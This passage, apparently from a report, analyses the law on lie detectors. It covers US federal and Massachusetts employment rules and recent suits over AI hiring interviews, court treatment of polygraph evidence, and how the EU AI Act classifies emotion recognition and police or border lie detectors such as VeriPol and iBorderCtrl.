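In September 2025 Civio won a larger case, when Spain's Supreme Court ruled that it could have the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. The judgment should make it harder for Spanish authorities to treat software as secret by default, but police can cite security and criminal investigations, which are stronger reasons for secrecy than those available for a discount scheme. VeriPol's code would also be less useful to outsiders than a record of which reports it flagged and which of those turned out to be false. They lack that record, whereas VeriPol's developers have already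 published the weights.

### The federal ban on testing workers

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is the main US law on lie detectors at work. It bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or applicant take a lie detector test. These employers also may not use the results of a test or punish someone for refusing one.

The Act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyzer or a similar mechanical or electrical device, if someone uses it or its results to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". The definition applies whether or not the device works and whatever signal it measures, so an eye-tracking test sold as a lie detector would very probably count.

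Federal, state and local governments are exempt from the ban as employers. The federal government may also test the staff of some contractors for defence and intelligence purposes. The Defense Department's planned successor to the polygraph therefore falls outside the ban, despite the National Research Council's warning against relying on polygraph screening. Governments can argue that they should look harder for spies because a spy does far more damage than a dishonest shop assistant, but the higher stakes do not make the test better at finding them.

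Private employers have a few narrow exemptions. For example, a company investigating a theft may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the property and the company has reasonable grounds to suspect them and explains those grounds in writing. It may not dismiss the employee based on the result alone. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some applicants.

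These exemptions cover only the polygraph, so a bank looking for an embezzler could ask a suspect to take a polygraph but not a voice stress test. Congress had a defensible reason to favor the older technology, because the evidence for voice stress analysis is much weaker. But employers could not use a more accurate device under these exemptions unless Congress changed the law.

It is less clear whether software that analyzes words counts as a lie detector. The Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral "honesty" tests from the definition, even when a machine scores them. A program that scores the wording of an applicant's answers could plausibly qualify for that exclusion, even though software has detected lies best from words.

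### A broader law in Massachusetts

The federal Act allows states to set stricter rules, and Massachusetts has done so. Its law covers the polygraph and "any other device, mechanism, instrument or written examination", according to the 2024 ruling in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, published by FindLaw. The law applies only if an examiner operates the test, or uses or interprets its results, for the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception". Verifying truthfulness or giving an opinion on a person's honesty also counts as such a purpose.

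| | Federal Act of 1988 | Massachusetts law |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Most private employers | Any employer |
| Technology | Polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and similar devices | Any device, mechanism or instrument |
| Written honesty tests | Excluded by regulation | Covered if used to judge honesty |
| Required notice | A poster in the workplace | A printed notice in every job application |

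The notice must tell applicants that Massachusetts employers may not require or administer a lie detector test as a condition of employment, and that violators face criminal penalties and civil liability. Employers must include it even if they have never considered using such a test.

A "person aggrieved" by a violation can sue within three years, alone or on behalf of others in the same position. *Massachusetts Do Applications Have Lie Detector Notice*, from the human resources association SHRM, puts statutory damages at $500 per violation. One applicant's claim would hardly justify a lawyer's time, but if a retailer left the notice off its website and 10,000 people applied, a class action could seek $5 million without showing that anyone lost a job.

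### What the judge decided in Baker v. CVS

Brendan Baker, the applicant who sued CVS, mainly accused the company of subjecting him to a lie detector test, in the form of a HireVue interview, and of leaving the required notice out of the application. He wanted to represent everyone who had applied for a CVS job in the state.

At that stage, CVS asked the court to throw out only the claim about the notice, so Judge Patti Saris did not decide whether a HireVue interview was a lie detector test. In her ruling of 16 February 2024, she decided two narrower questions.

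The first concerned standing, the requirement that a person suing in federal court have suffered a concrete injury. In 2021 the Supreme Court had made it harder to sue over missing information, and appeals courts disagreed about how much harder. Some required the person to show that the omission had a further consequence. Saris found that Baker met even this stricter test, because he alleged that he sat the interview because he had not seen the notice. She reasoned that the notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically".

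CVS also argued that the law gave individuals no right to sue over the notice requirement. Saris disagreed because the statute allows suits for any violation of the subsection that contains it. She added in a footnote that standing might well differ for applicants who never took the interview.

Saris wrote in the ruling that the notice would not have specifically told Baker "that the HireVue Interview was a lie detector test". That description of the interview is Baker's allegation, not a finding by the court, because at that point in a case a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

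ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, headed its account of the ruling with a warning that using new technology to vet applicants can violate the lie detector law. That might lead an employer to think a court had said this about HireVue. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) describes the ruling more precisely, as being about the notice and Baker's right to sue over it.

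The parties told the court on 17 July 2024 that they had reached a tentative settlement, according to Law360. As a result, no court heard evidence about what the software did with Baker's video or whether CVS used the score to judge anyone's honesty.

### The suits that followed

Within about two months of the settlement, Baker's lawyers filed two new suits against retailers over the notice. By May 2025 a single New York firm had brought more than 20 cases in a year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025). In many of them, the same people made identical claims against several employers, and most of the suits did not concern actual lie detection.

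In November 2025, a state judge, Barry-Smith, dismissed four combined cases against Nike, Bloomingdale's, Warby Parker and Walmart because none of these companies used lie detectors. The applicants had not received a notice they were entitled to, but he found that this "had no actual impact" on them. He held that a "person aggrieved" must have suffered more than minimal harm.

Barry-Smith did reject the retailers' broader argument that individuals can never sue over the notice, though a different state judge had accepted a similar argument in 2016. His reading on this point is close to Saris's. His decision is also consistent with her footnote, because the applicants in his case had never taken anything resembling a lie detector test.

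The legal reporter Pat Murphy (2025), in *Judge*, quotes two employment lawyers who dislike the result. One wondered whether it makes the notice requirement superfluous, and the other feared that employers would feel free to leave the notice out. Their concern is reasonable, because the notice is most useful to applicants who do not know that they are taking a lie detector test, and those applicants are also the least likely to discover that they have a claim. On the other hand, awarding $500 each to several thousand people who never took a lie detector test is a poor way to protect workers from such tests.

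#### Does it matter what the software can do?

*Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase* came closer to addressing the question that Baker's settlement left open. Mozart Saint Cyr applied to the bank in 2023 and 2024 and alleged that it asked him to take a HireVue interview that analyzed his language, tone and facial cues. HireVue had dropped facial analysis from new assessments by then, so at least part of his description may have been out of date.

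A federal judge dismissed the lie detector claim on 22 October 2025. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*, he held that Saint Cyr's complaint showed only that the interviews "could constitute lie detector tests when used for that purpose", and did not plausibly allege that JPMorgan used them that way. An extract in *Employment* (2025), a digest of the ruling, suggests that the outcome might differ for a product used mainly for lie detection, because the buyer's purpose would be obvious.

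This reading keeps the law within sensible limits. Nearly any interview can reveal something about an applicant's honesty, so a ban on everything that might do so would cover an ordinary conversation with a manager. But applicants rarely know why an employer wants a score, and the evidence is in emails and contracts that they can usually demand only after a judge has allowed the case to proceed.

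The judge sent Saint Cyr's notice claim to state court because, without a viable lie detector claim, he had no standing in federal court. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, but their own requirements can defeat the same kind of claim, as the Nike decision showed five weeks later.

Two rulings in February 2026 depended heavily on what employers had told applicants. In one, a Massachusetts judge dismissed a suit against AT&T on 5 February, rejecting the idea that an instruction to answer honestly turned a job assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*).

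On 18 February Judge William Young allowed Justin Korn's case against Amazon to continue, finding it plausible that the company's "workstyle assessment" met the legal definition of a lie detector. Korn had taken the assessment, which asks applicants to choose among descriptions of how they like to work. HR Dive reports that Amazon warned applicants that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses" and that attempts to plagiarise, fabricate or get outside help would affect their applications.

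Young's ruling does not establish that Amazon used a lie detector. Plagiarism and outside help are cheating, and detecting them is not lie detection. The word "fabricate" is ambiguous because it could mean inventing an answer about oneself. The outcome of the case may depend on evidence about what the mechanisms check.

The JPMorgan case went to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. At the hearing on 28 July 2026, the judges appeared to doubt that the bank's screening tool was the kind of test the state bans, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026). Judges' questions at a hearing are only a rough guide to their decision, and the highest court of Massachusetts has the final say on what the state's law means.

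### Why trial courts reject the results

American courts have been wary of lie detectors for more than a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear about a blood-pressure test that supported his denial. William Marston, the Harvard researcher who helped start the field, had given him the test. A federal appeals court in Washington kept the test out because it had not yet gained general acceptance among scientists.

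Federal judges now apply a more flexible standard from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether it is generally accepted. The error rate would be a particular problem for an automated lie detector, since nobody has published a field error rate for iBorderCtrl, TRESSPASS or VeriPol.

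In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine wanted to introduce a polygraph result that supported his claim that he had not knowingly taken the drug. The Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on polygraph evidence in military trials because experts did not agree about its reliability. Four of the nine justices added that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job, and that jurors might give too much weight to an expert who appears to do it for them.

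Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted to uphold the ban, said it was inconsistent for the government to stress the polygraph's inaccuracy in court while relying on it for vital security decisions. A conviction arguably needs stronger proof than a security check does, though that distinction may not persuade someone who loses a career over a polygraph.

Many states exclude polygraph results altogether, some admit them if both sides agreed beforehand, and New Mexico allows them under certain conditions. New Jersey permits such agreements, and under one of them a jury heard that Emmanuel Mervilus, the port worker convicted of robbery, had failed his test.

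German courts reach a similar result but have changed their reasons. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, banned the polygraph even for defendants who wanted to take it. It held that recording a person's involuntary reactions violated human dignity and the freedom to decide what to reveal. In 1998 the court dropped this objection to voluntary tests. It still excluded the results, calling the usual method "completely unsuitable" as evidence because researchers had not shown that any particular bodily response indicates a lie.

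The newer reasoning is more vulnerable to better evidence, because a good enough study could end a ban based on unreliability. Greater accuracy would not weaken a ban based on dignity, and might even make the machine more objectionable. A few courts in Saxony have already accepted polygraph results that helped to clear someone, mainly in disputes over alleged child abuse.

Spanish courts have generally refused polygraph evidence too. They leave it to the judge to assess a witness's credibility, and the constitution protects accused people from having to testify against themselves. This is consistent with the interior ministry's explanation that it dropped VeriPol because the results were not valid in court.

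Excluding lie-detector results can hurt the accused as well as help them. Frye and Scheffer both wanted to use test results that supported their case. A strict ban denies an innocent defendant helpful evidence, but it spares defendants who refuse a test from having to explain why.

### Why exclusion does not stop the police

Rules of evidence control what a court hears at trial, but police do not need admissible evidence to decide which complainant to call back or which suspect to press harder. What they find as a result is often admissible in its own right. If VeriPol flagged a report and the complainant then confessed to inventing the robbery, prosecutors could use the confession without mentioning the score.

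The US Supreme Court considered a similar sequence in *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982). Charles Fields, a soldier accused of rape, asked for a polygraph and gave up his right to have a lawyer present. After the test, an investigator told him he had shown signs of deception and asked if he could explain why. Fields then admitted having had sex with the woman but said she had consented. The court held that his earlier waiver also covered these questions, so the jury could hear his answer.

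In 2013, a judge in Aragon, Spain, authorised a brain-wave version of the concealed information test on a man suspected of killing his wife. Investigators wanted to find her body. Such a test can be valuable even if its results are never presented in court, because finding a body where the test indicated would be far better evidence than the brain waves.

In England, the Offender Management Act 2007 allows the authorities to require some sex offenders released from prison to take polygraph tests. Prosecutors cannot use the results, or what the offender says during the session, as evidence against that person in a criminal case. Probation officers can still act on what they learn, which may lead to the offender's return to prison.

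Keeping a detector out of court also removes one of the few occasions when an independent expert can examine the tool and a lawyer can question the person who operated it. If police use a score only to direct their inquiries, the defence may never learn that it existed. The person it affected then cannot show that the software misread an officer's terse summary or a nervous face.

### When the legal test is what a device is for

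Both the federal Act and the Massachusetts law define a lie detector mainly by its purpose, which has kept them usable as technology has changed. Neither legislature had to foresee webcam interviews or pupil tracking, and a worker does not have to prove that a device can detect lies. The word "purporting" in the Massachusetts law is especially helpful because it covers devices whether or not they work.

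The weakness is that a company can change how it describes a product more easily than it can change the product. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid vendors who use phrases such as "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", to ask existing suppliers to reword their material, and to train recruiters not to use those terms. This is sensible legal advice, but an employer could follow all of it without changing how the software scores applicants. The dispute over whether the TRESSPASS interview tool was a lie detector shows how much room there is to disagree about what to call a product.

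This is less of a problem for courts deciding what evidence to admit, because they ask whether a method is reliable, whatever its makers call it. Employment law could similarly focus on how an employer uses the result. The 1988 Act already allows this, since it covers devices "the results of which are used" to give an opinion on honesty. If a recruiter rejects people because a low "integrity" score marks them as dishonest, the vendor's choice of words should matter much less. An applicant would still have to find out that they were rejected for this reason.

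## How does the EU AI Act treat lie detection?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans software that infers job applicants' emotions from their faces or voices. It does not ban lie detectors for police and border authorities, but classes them as high-risk AI systems, which must meet requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. No requirement expressly obliges developers to prove that their software can measure lying at all. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027.

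### What the Act means by emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. On the Commission's reading, the data does not have to reveal who the person is, so recordings of a heartbeat, eye movements or typing rhythm can qualify. Written words do not qualify. In its 2025 guidance on the Act's bans, the Commission counts software that infers feelings from how someone types as emotion recognition, but not software that judges an article's tone from its wording.

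Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, gives anger, shame and amusement among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and also the mere detection of an obvious expression, unless the software infers an emotion from it. A broadcaster can therefore count how often its presenters smile without doing emotion recognition, but software that concludes from the smile that a presenter is happy falls under the definition. Calling the result an "attitude" makes no difference, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft, issued for consultation in May 2026, covers lie detectors in some detail, but it is not binding and the final version may differ.

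A liar, as usually defined, intends someone to believe something false. A detector that infers lying from a face or voice therefore infers an intention, so the wording of Article 3(39) seems to cover it. The Commission has been inconsistent. In its 2025 guidance, it mentioned lie detectors as a police use of emotion recognition. In its 2026 draft, it says that polygraphs and similar tools "pursue a different purpose", because they infer deception and not states such as sadness or anger. It adds that such a tool may also count as emotion recognition if it uses an emotion, such as fear, as a proxy for lying. On that view, a detector based on mental effort might not count. The classification affects whether an employer may use the detector, whether the person has a right to be told about it, and who checks the software.

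Recital 44 records "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them in the same way. It also states that the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and are hard to generalise. Barrett and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their review of facial expressions, which the Commission's 2025 guidance cites in its footnotes. These doubts apply wherever emotion recognition is used, but the recital calls for a ban only at work and in education, citing the imbalance of power there.

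### Does the ban cover lie detection in hiring?

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. A company that violates this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In its 2025 guidance, the Commission interprets "workplace" to cover candidates during selection and hiring, because the employer already has power over them at that stage. That would include an applicant answering questions on a webcam at home. The Commission gives emotion recognition during recruitment as an example of a prohibited use.

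The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices, but not software that looks for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property from theft or fraud, so an employer looking for dishonest staff could not rely on it. A taxi company might argue that screening drivers for violent pasts protects passengers, but it would have to show that less intrusive methods would not work, and a criminal record check would usually be enough.

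The harder question is whether a lie detector infers emotions. The definition of emotion recognition names emotions and intentions, while the ban names only emotions. This difference affects some detectors more than others:

- **Fear or stress.** A voice stress analyzer, or software that looks for fear in a face, infers an emotion on the way to its verdict. The ban very probably covers it. The Commission's guidance treats measuring employees' anxiety or general stress levels as prohibited.
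- **Mental effort.** EyeDetect's makers say that it picks up the effort of lying from the eyes. Effort is not an emotion in the ordinary sense, so the ban covers this detector only if it extends to intentions.
- **No named state.** A model trained directly on truthful and deceptive clips may never label an emotion. Its developer could argue that it infers only deception, though it may in practice be responding to signs of nervousness.

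The argument for a narrow reading is textual. Legislators wrote "emotions or intentions" in one article and "emotions" in another, and a court may assume the difference is deliberate. The sentence in Recital 44 that calls for the ban also refers only to a person's "emotional state". With fines this large, companies can reasonably expect clear notice of what is forbidden.

The Commission favours the wider reading. Its 2025 guidance says that the ban should have a similar scope to the rules on emotion recognition systems, and refers to "emotions or intentions" when explaining it. The wider reading fits the purpose of the ban better, because an applicant is just as powerless whether the software infers fear or an intention to deceive. But the guidance cannot amend the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the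 implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) acknowledge. Until the court rules on the ban's scope, an employer that used a lie detector based on mental effort would be taking a serious legal risk, but would have a respectable defence.

The Commission's guidance allows a university to track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are using forbidden material, because this does not identify an emotion. The same reasoning should apply to software that checks for cheating in job interviews, as long as it does not also infer anxiety. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that scores a candidate's "integrity" from their face, since integrity is a lasting trait rather than an emotion or intention. The ban would apply if the software calculated the score from inferred emotions, but perhaps not otherwise.

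Software that falls outside the ban is still subject to the Act. A separate provision classifies tools for evaluating job candidates as high-risk, whatever data they use. EU countries may also adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

### Why the Act does not ban police and border detectors

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the ban on inferring emotions to cover law enforcement and border management too. The final text, a compromise with national governments, covers only work and education. Police and border detectors instead appear in the list of high-risk uses in the AI Act's *Annex III*:

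- Point 1(c) covers AI systems for emotion recognition in any setting.
- Point 6(b) covers AI that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use "as polygraphs or similar tools".
- Point 7(a) covers the same tools when migration, asylum or border authorities use them.

Points 1, 6 and 7 apply to these systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. The Act therefore sets conditions for a police lie detector without giving police permission to use one. Recital 63 states this explicitly and lists laws on polygraphs among the rules that still apply, so a country that bans police polygraphs can keep its ban.

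This condition would have been a serious obstacle for iBorderCtrl, because the project lacked a legal basis for using its lie detector at borders, and being listed in Annex III does not provide one. A border authority would still need a law authorising the interview and would have to respect data protection, fundamental rights and the right to seek asylum.

Critics can fairly object that listing lie detectors among regulated products makes them look more acceptable than they are. The practical defence is that some countries may permit these tools anyway, and their police would face fewer requirements without the list. The list does not show whether any country permits them.

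Some of the Act's other bans could still apply to a particular tool. The European Commission warns in its draft that software that scores migrants' general trustworthiness from their reactions or behaviour over time may amount to prohibited social scoring. Software said to detect "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may fall under the ban on predicting crimes solely from someone's profile or personality. Judging whether a traveller has lied about what is in a suitcase is different from predicting that they will commit a crime, but a developer who advertised both functions would have to consider both sets of rules.

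The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European counterpart to the Pentagon's lie-detector research could therefore be exempt. If a provider intends a system for both police and intelligence services, the European Commission considers it high-risk, although the intelligence service would not have to meet the Act's obligations for users.

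### Which tools count as "similar" to a polygraph?

The European Commission's draft names voice stress analysis, eye tracking, pupil measurement, brain imaging and the analysis of microexpressions, body language or speech as similar to a polygraph. The purpose of the software matters more than the sensor, as the draft's examples show:

| Setting | Counts as a polygraph or similar tool | Does not count |
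|---|---|---|
| Border interview | Gives the guard a "supplementary credibility indicator" based on what the traveller says and does | Transcribes or translates the interview |
| Visa interview | Analyzes the applicant's voice and answers for signs of untruthfulness | Writes a neutral summary with no score or recommendation |
| Police interview | Reads microexpressions, or tracks a suspect's eyes and pupils, to assess credibility | Transcribes the interview and flags changes in tone without drawing conclusions about truthfulness |
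| Review of examiners | – | Flags inconsistencies in how polygraph examiners interpret similar cases |

Neutral transcription is easy to classify, but software that flags changes in tone is harder. An officer who sees a flag where a suspect's voice rose will probably wonder whether the suspect was lying, even if the software doesn't label the answer as a lie. The European Commission says such software might still count as emotion recognition.

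The interview tool from the TRESSPASS project would raise the same issue. TNO argued that the tool only registered behaviour, which might keep it out of point 7(a). But point 1(c) would apply in any case, because the tool also suggested emotions that might explain the behaviour the camera recorded.

Classification depends on the use the provider intends, which gives companies a reason to describe their products carefully. Under the draft guidelines, authorities should assess the combined system if a developer splits a lie detector into several modules, which limits one way of exploiting this rule. A module that only cleans up video and locates points on the face could be exempt by itself, but not as part of a system that also scores credibility.

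General-purpose chatbots raise a different problem, because their makers do not sell them as lie detectors. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A police force that adopted a chatbot to judge witness statements would probably take on those duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access, unless the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

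### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

iBorderCtrl, VeriPol and most hiring tools leave the final decision to a person. The European Commission says in its draft that this has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because a reviewer does not change what the software is for. Human oversight is one of the duties of a high-risk system, so it would be odd if providing it removed the system from the high-risk class.

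Article 6(3) does exempt some systems that appear in Annex III but do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the software does at least one of the following:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into fixed folders.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
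4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing documents.

A credibility score does not fit any of these. It evaluates what the officer has to decide, usually before the officer has decided it. The European Commission states that scoring or ranking material goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that software that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for the decision. Using VeriPol's scores only to decide which reports to examine first, as its developers suggested, would still be ranking.

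The exemption also never applies to software that profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. The legal definition gives a person's "reliability" and "behaviour" as examples, so a tool that estimates whether someone is telling the truth will almost always meet that definition.

The European Commission mentions over-reliance and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much) when it explains why lie detectors at borders are high-risk even if a guard makes the decision. The experiments described earlier give this concern only mixed support. People often discounted a machine's accusations, but seeing its verdict still changed how often they accused others of lying.

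### How four systems would be classified

No authority or court has classified the systems below. The table applies the Act's text and the draft guidelines to each system as if someone wanted to use it today.

| System | Likely class | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| iBorderCtrl | High-risk under points 7(a) and 1(c), and probably 7(b) | It infers deception from travellers' faces for border authorities and feeds the result into a wider risk score, which point 7(b) covers. Travellers are not at work or in education, so the emotion ban does not apply. |
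| VeriPol | High-risk, most clearly under point 6(c) | It uses only text, so it is not emotion recognition and is a doubtful match for "polygraphs or similar tools". It does assess whether police should believe a complainant's account. |
| Facial scoring of job applicants | Banned if it infers emotions, otherwise high-risk under point 4(a) | The Commission extends the workplace ban to recruitment. Point 4(a) covers any AI system for evaluating candidates. |
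| Text-only interview score | High-risk under point 4(a) | Words are not biometric data, so the emotion ban does not apply, but the software still evaluates candidates. |

VeriPol is the hardest of the four to classify. It has the same purpose as a polygraph, finding lies, which is an argument for putting it under point 6(b). But the European Commission describes polygraphs as measuring bodily responses, and its examples of similar tools all analyze the person's body, voice or behaviour. VeriPol counted words in a report written by an officer, so the complainant did not have to be present for the analysis.

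Point 6(c) covers AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting a crime. The European Commission includes tools that assess witnesses' credibility, for example by checking whether their statements are consistent. A person who reports being robbed is normally the main witness to the robbery, so a tool that assesses the credibility of robbery reports fits this category well.

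Police might argue that point 6(c) does not cover VeriPol, because the draft limits that point to open investigations and the software only sorted incoming reports. That argument would be weak for the older open cases on which officers ran the software during its pilot. Even for new reports, point 6(e) may apply, because it covers profiling people to detect crimes, and falsely reporting a robbery is a crime. VeriPol could fall outside the high-risk class only if regulators read all three points narrowly.

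The facial scoring that HireVue's critics described would be much easier to classify as emotion inference. Software that scores applicants partly by labelling their expressions as joy, anger or contempt infers emotions from biometric data during recruitment. HireVue dropped facial analysis from new assessments four years before the ban took effect.

A developer can change how the Act treats a text-only score by adding a feature. RAND's experiment on background interviews measured speaking pace as well as words. Pace comes from the voice, so an employer that used it to infer nervousness could again fall under the ban.

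#### Would iBorderCtrl's status as research matter?

The Commission defended iBorderCtrl as a research project, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. The laboratory study with staged suitcases would be exempt, but the border pilots probably would not, because the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions.

Under Article 60, the developers of such a system need an approved testing plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people they test. They must also ensure that officials can reverse or disregard the system's output. They must report the final outcome to the supervising authority, but the Article does not require them to publish it. Even so, the reporting requirement would be an improvement on iBorderCtrl, whose pilots did not establish how often the software was wrong.

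### What the high-risk duties require

The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A police force that builds and uses its own lie detector is both provider and deployer.

#### Before anyone uses the system

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This includes risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a guard treating a score as conclusive. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and keep the assessment up to date.

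Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. iBorderCtrl's use of mostly white European volunteers and VeriPol's reliance on lies that police had already exposed would be hard to defend under these requirements.

Providers also have to look for bias, which may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments allow them to use such data when nothing else will work, provided they protect it and delete it afterwards. The amendments extend this permission to deployers, so a border authority could check whether its lie detector makes more mistakes about some groups, although the amendments do not require it to.

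Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The technical documentation must include accuracy for the particular groups on whom the system will be used. If these rules had applied to iBorderCtrl, its developers could not have relied on a test with only one truthful woman. But the Act sets no minimum figure, and it doesn't expressly require providers to state how many flags will be correct at a realistic base rate, which is what a guard most needs to know.

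The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard its output (Article 14). The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but has no such rule for lie detectors.

**Registration.** Providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database. Hiring systems go in the public part, while police, migration and border systems go in a secure part that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. This secrecy can protect investigations, but it also prevents travellers from using the database to find out whether a border authority has a lie detector.

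#### Once an authority or employer uses it

Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority (Article 26). These conditions are sensible but don't guarantee good decisions. In the experiments described earlier, people who could overrule a lie detector could not tell which of its results were wrong.

Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could result, how oversight will work and what they will do if something goes wrong, then send the results to the supervising authority. The 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. Most private employers do not have to do a fundamental rights assessment.

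Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell people clearly, no later than their first exposure, that the system is in use. According to the European Commission, this duty does not apply if the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. Police questioning a suspect could rely on this exception. A border guard looking for drug smugglers is investigating a crime, but one checking whether a visitor plans to overstay may not be. A single automated interview might include questions of both kinds.

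Under a separate duty in Article 26, organizations must tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them, even if the system analyzes only text. An employer would therefore have to tell applicants that it uses software to score the text of their interviews. For police tools, the Act refers to the data protection rules for law enforcement, which let authorities delay or limit what they tell someone to protect an investigation. A complainant might not learn promptly, or in any detail, that software had flagged their report as possibly false.

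Telling people about a system does not make it lawful. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that an employer who gives notice of emotion recognition must still comply with the workplace ban.

Someone who is turned away or rejected partly because of a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision (Article 86). This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, though other laws can restrict the right. An applicant could use it to learn that an interview score had counted against them, but they are less likely to learn why the software produced that score, especially if its developers do not know.

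### Who checks that a system complies?

The provider of any Annex III system other than a biometric one assesses the system itself, signs a declaration and can then put it on the market. This would apply to VeriPol and to a tool that scores interviews from text alone. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

Biometric systems under point 1, including emotion recognition, can face an outside assessment. The European Commission's draft says that a border system covered by both point 1 and point 7 will need one. Article 43 is somewhat more lenient, because it lets a provider that fully applies official EU technical standards assess itself. If those standards do not exist, or the provider does not fully apply them, an outside assessment is compulsory. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, the public authority that supervises them carries out this assessment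 instead of a private testing body.

A developer may therefore need someone else's approval for a lie detector that counts as emotion recognition, but can approve it alone if it counts only as a polygraph-like tool under point 6(b) or 7(a). The definition of emotion recognition refers to intentions, which is a strong reason to include every lie detector that reads faces or voices, but the Commission's draft leaves this open to dispute. It would be strange if a developer could avoid an outside check by showing that its software detects lies without detecting fear, since the accusation against the person would be the same.

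### Must a developer show that lying is measurable?

No article of the EU AI Act directly addresses whether lie detection works. Recital 44 expresses doubts about the science of emotion recognition, but recitals do not create duties. For police and border systems, the Act turns those doubts into requirements about how to build, test and use the software.

Article 10 comes closest to requiring proof that a lie detector works. It requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developers of a face-reading lie detector would have to state, for example, that they assume certain small facial movements indicate deception, but they would not clearly have to prove it.

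Suppose developers tested lie-detection software on volunteers, some of whom they had told to lie, found it 75% accurate, declared that figure and warned border guards not to rely on it alone. They could claim to have met the Act's duties on risk, data, accuracy and oversight, although they had shown only that the software could tell the two groups of volunteers apart in a laboratory.

A strict assessor could refuse to accept this on several grounds. The data must suit the setting, and staged lies are a poor substitute for real ones. Accuracy must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and where few travellers lie, most of the people flagged by a detector that is right 75% of the time would be honest. The assessor could also find the remaining risk to honest travellers unacceptable. Together, these duties could require good evidence from the field.

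But this depends on how the assessor reads words like "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable", and for many systems the assessor is the developer. Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A developer could use this to argue that 75% is appropriate because nobody else does much better. Technical standards could settle some of these points by specifying how to test a system that infers a mental state, but the EU's standards for high-risk AI are late.

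### When do the rules apply?

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
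| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in Annex III, including those used by police, border authorities and employers |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, an authority that introduces a lie detector does not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The notice duty already applies if the detector counts as emotion recognition and the crime exception does not cover it. Data protection law and national rules on police powers also apply.

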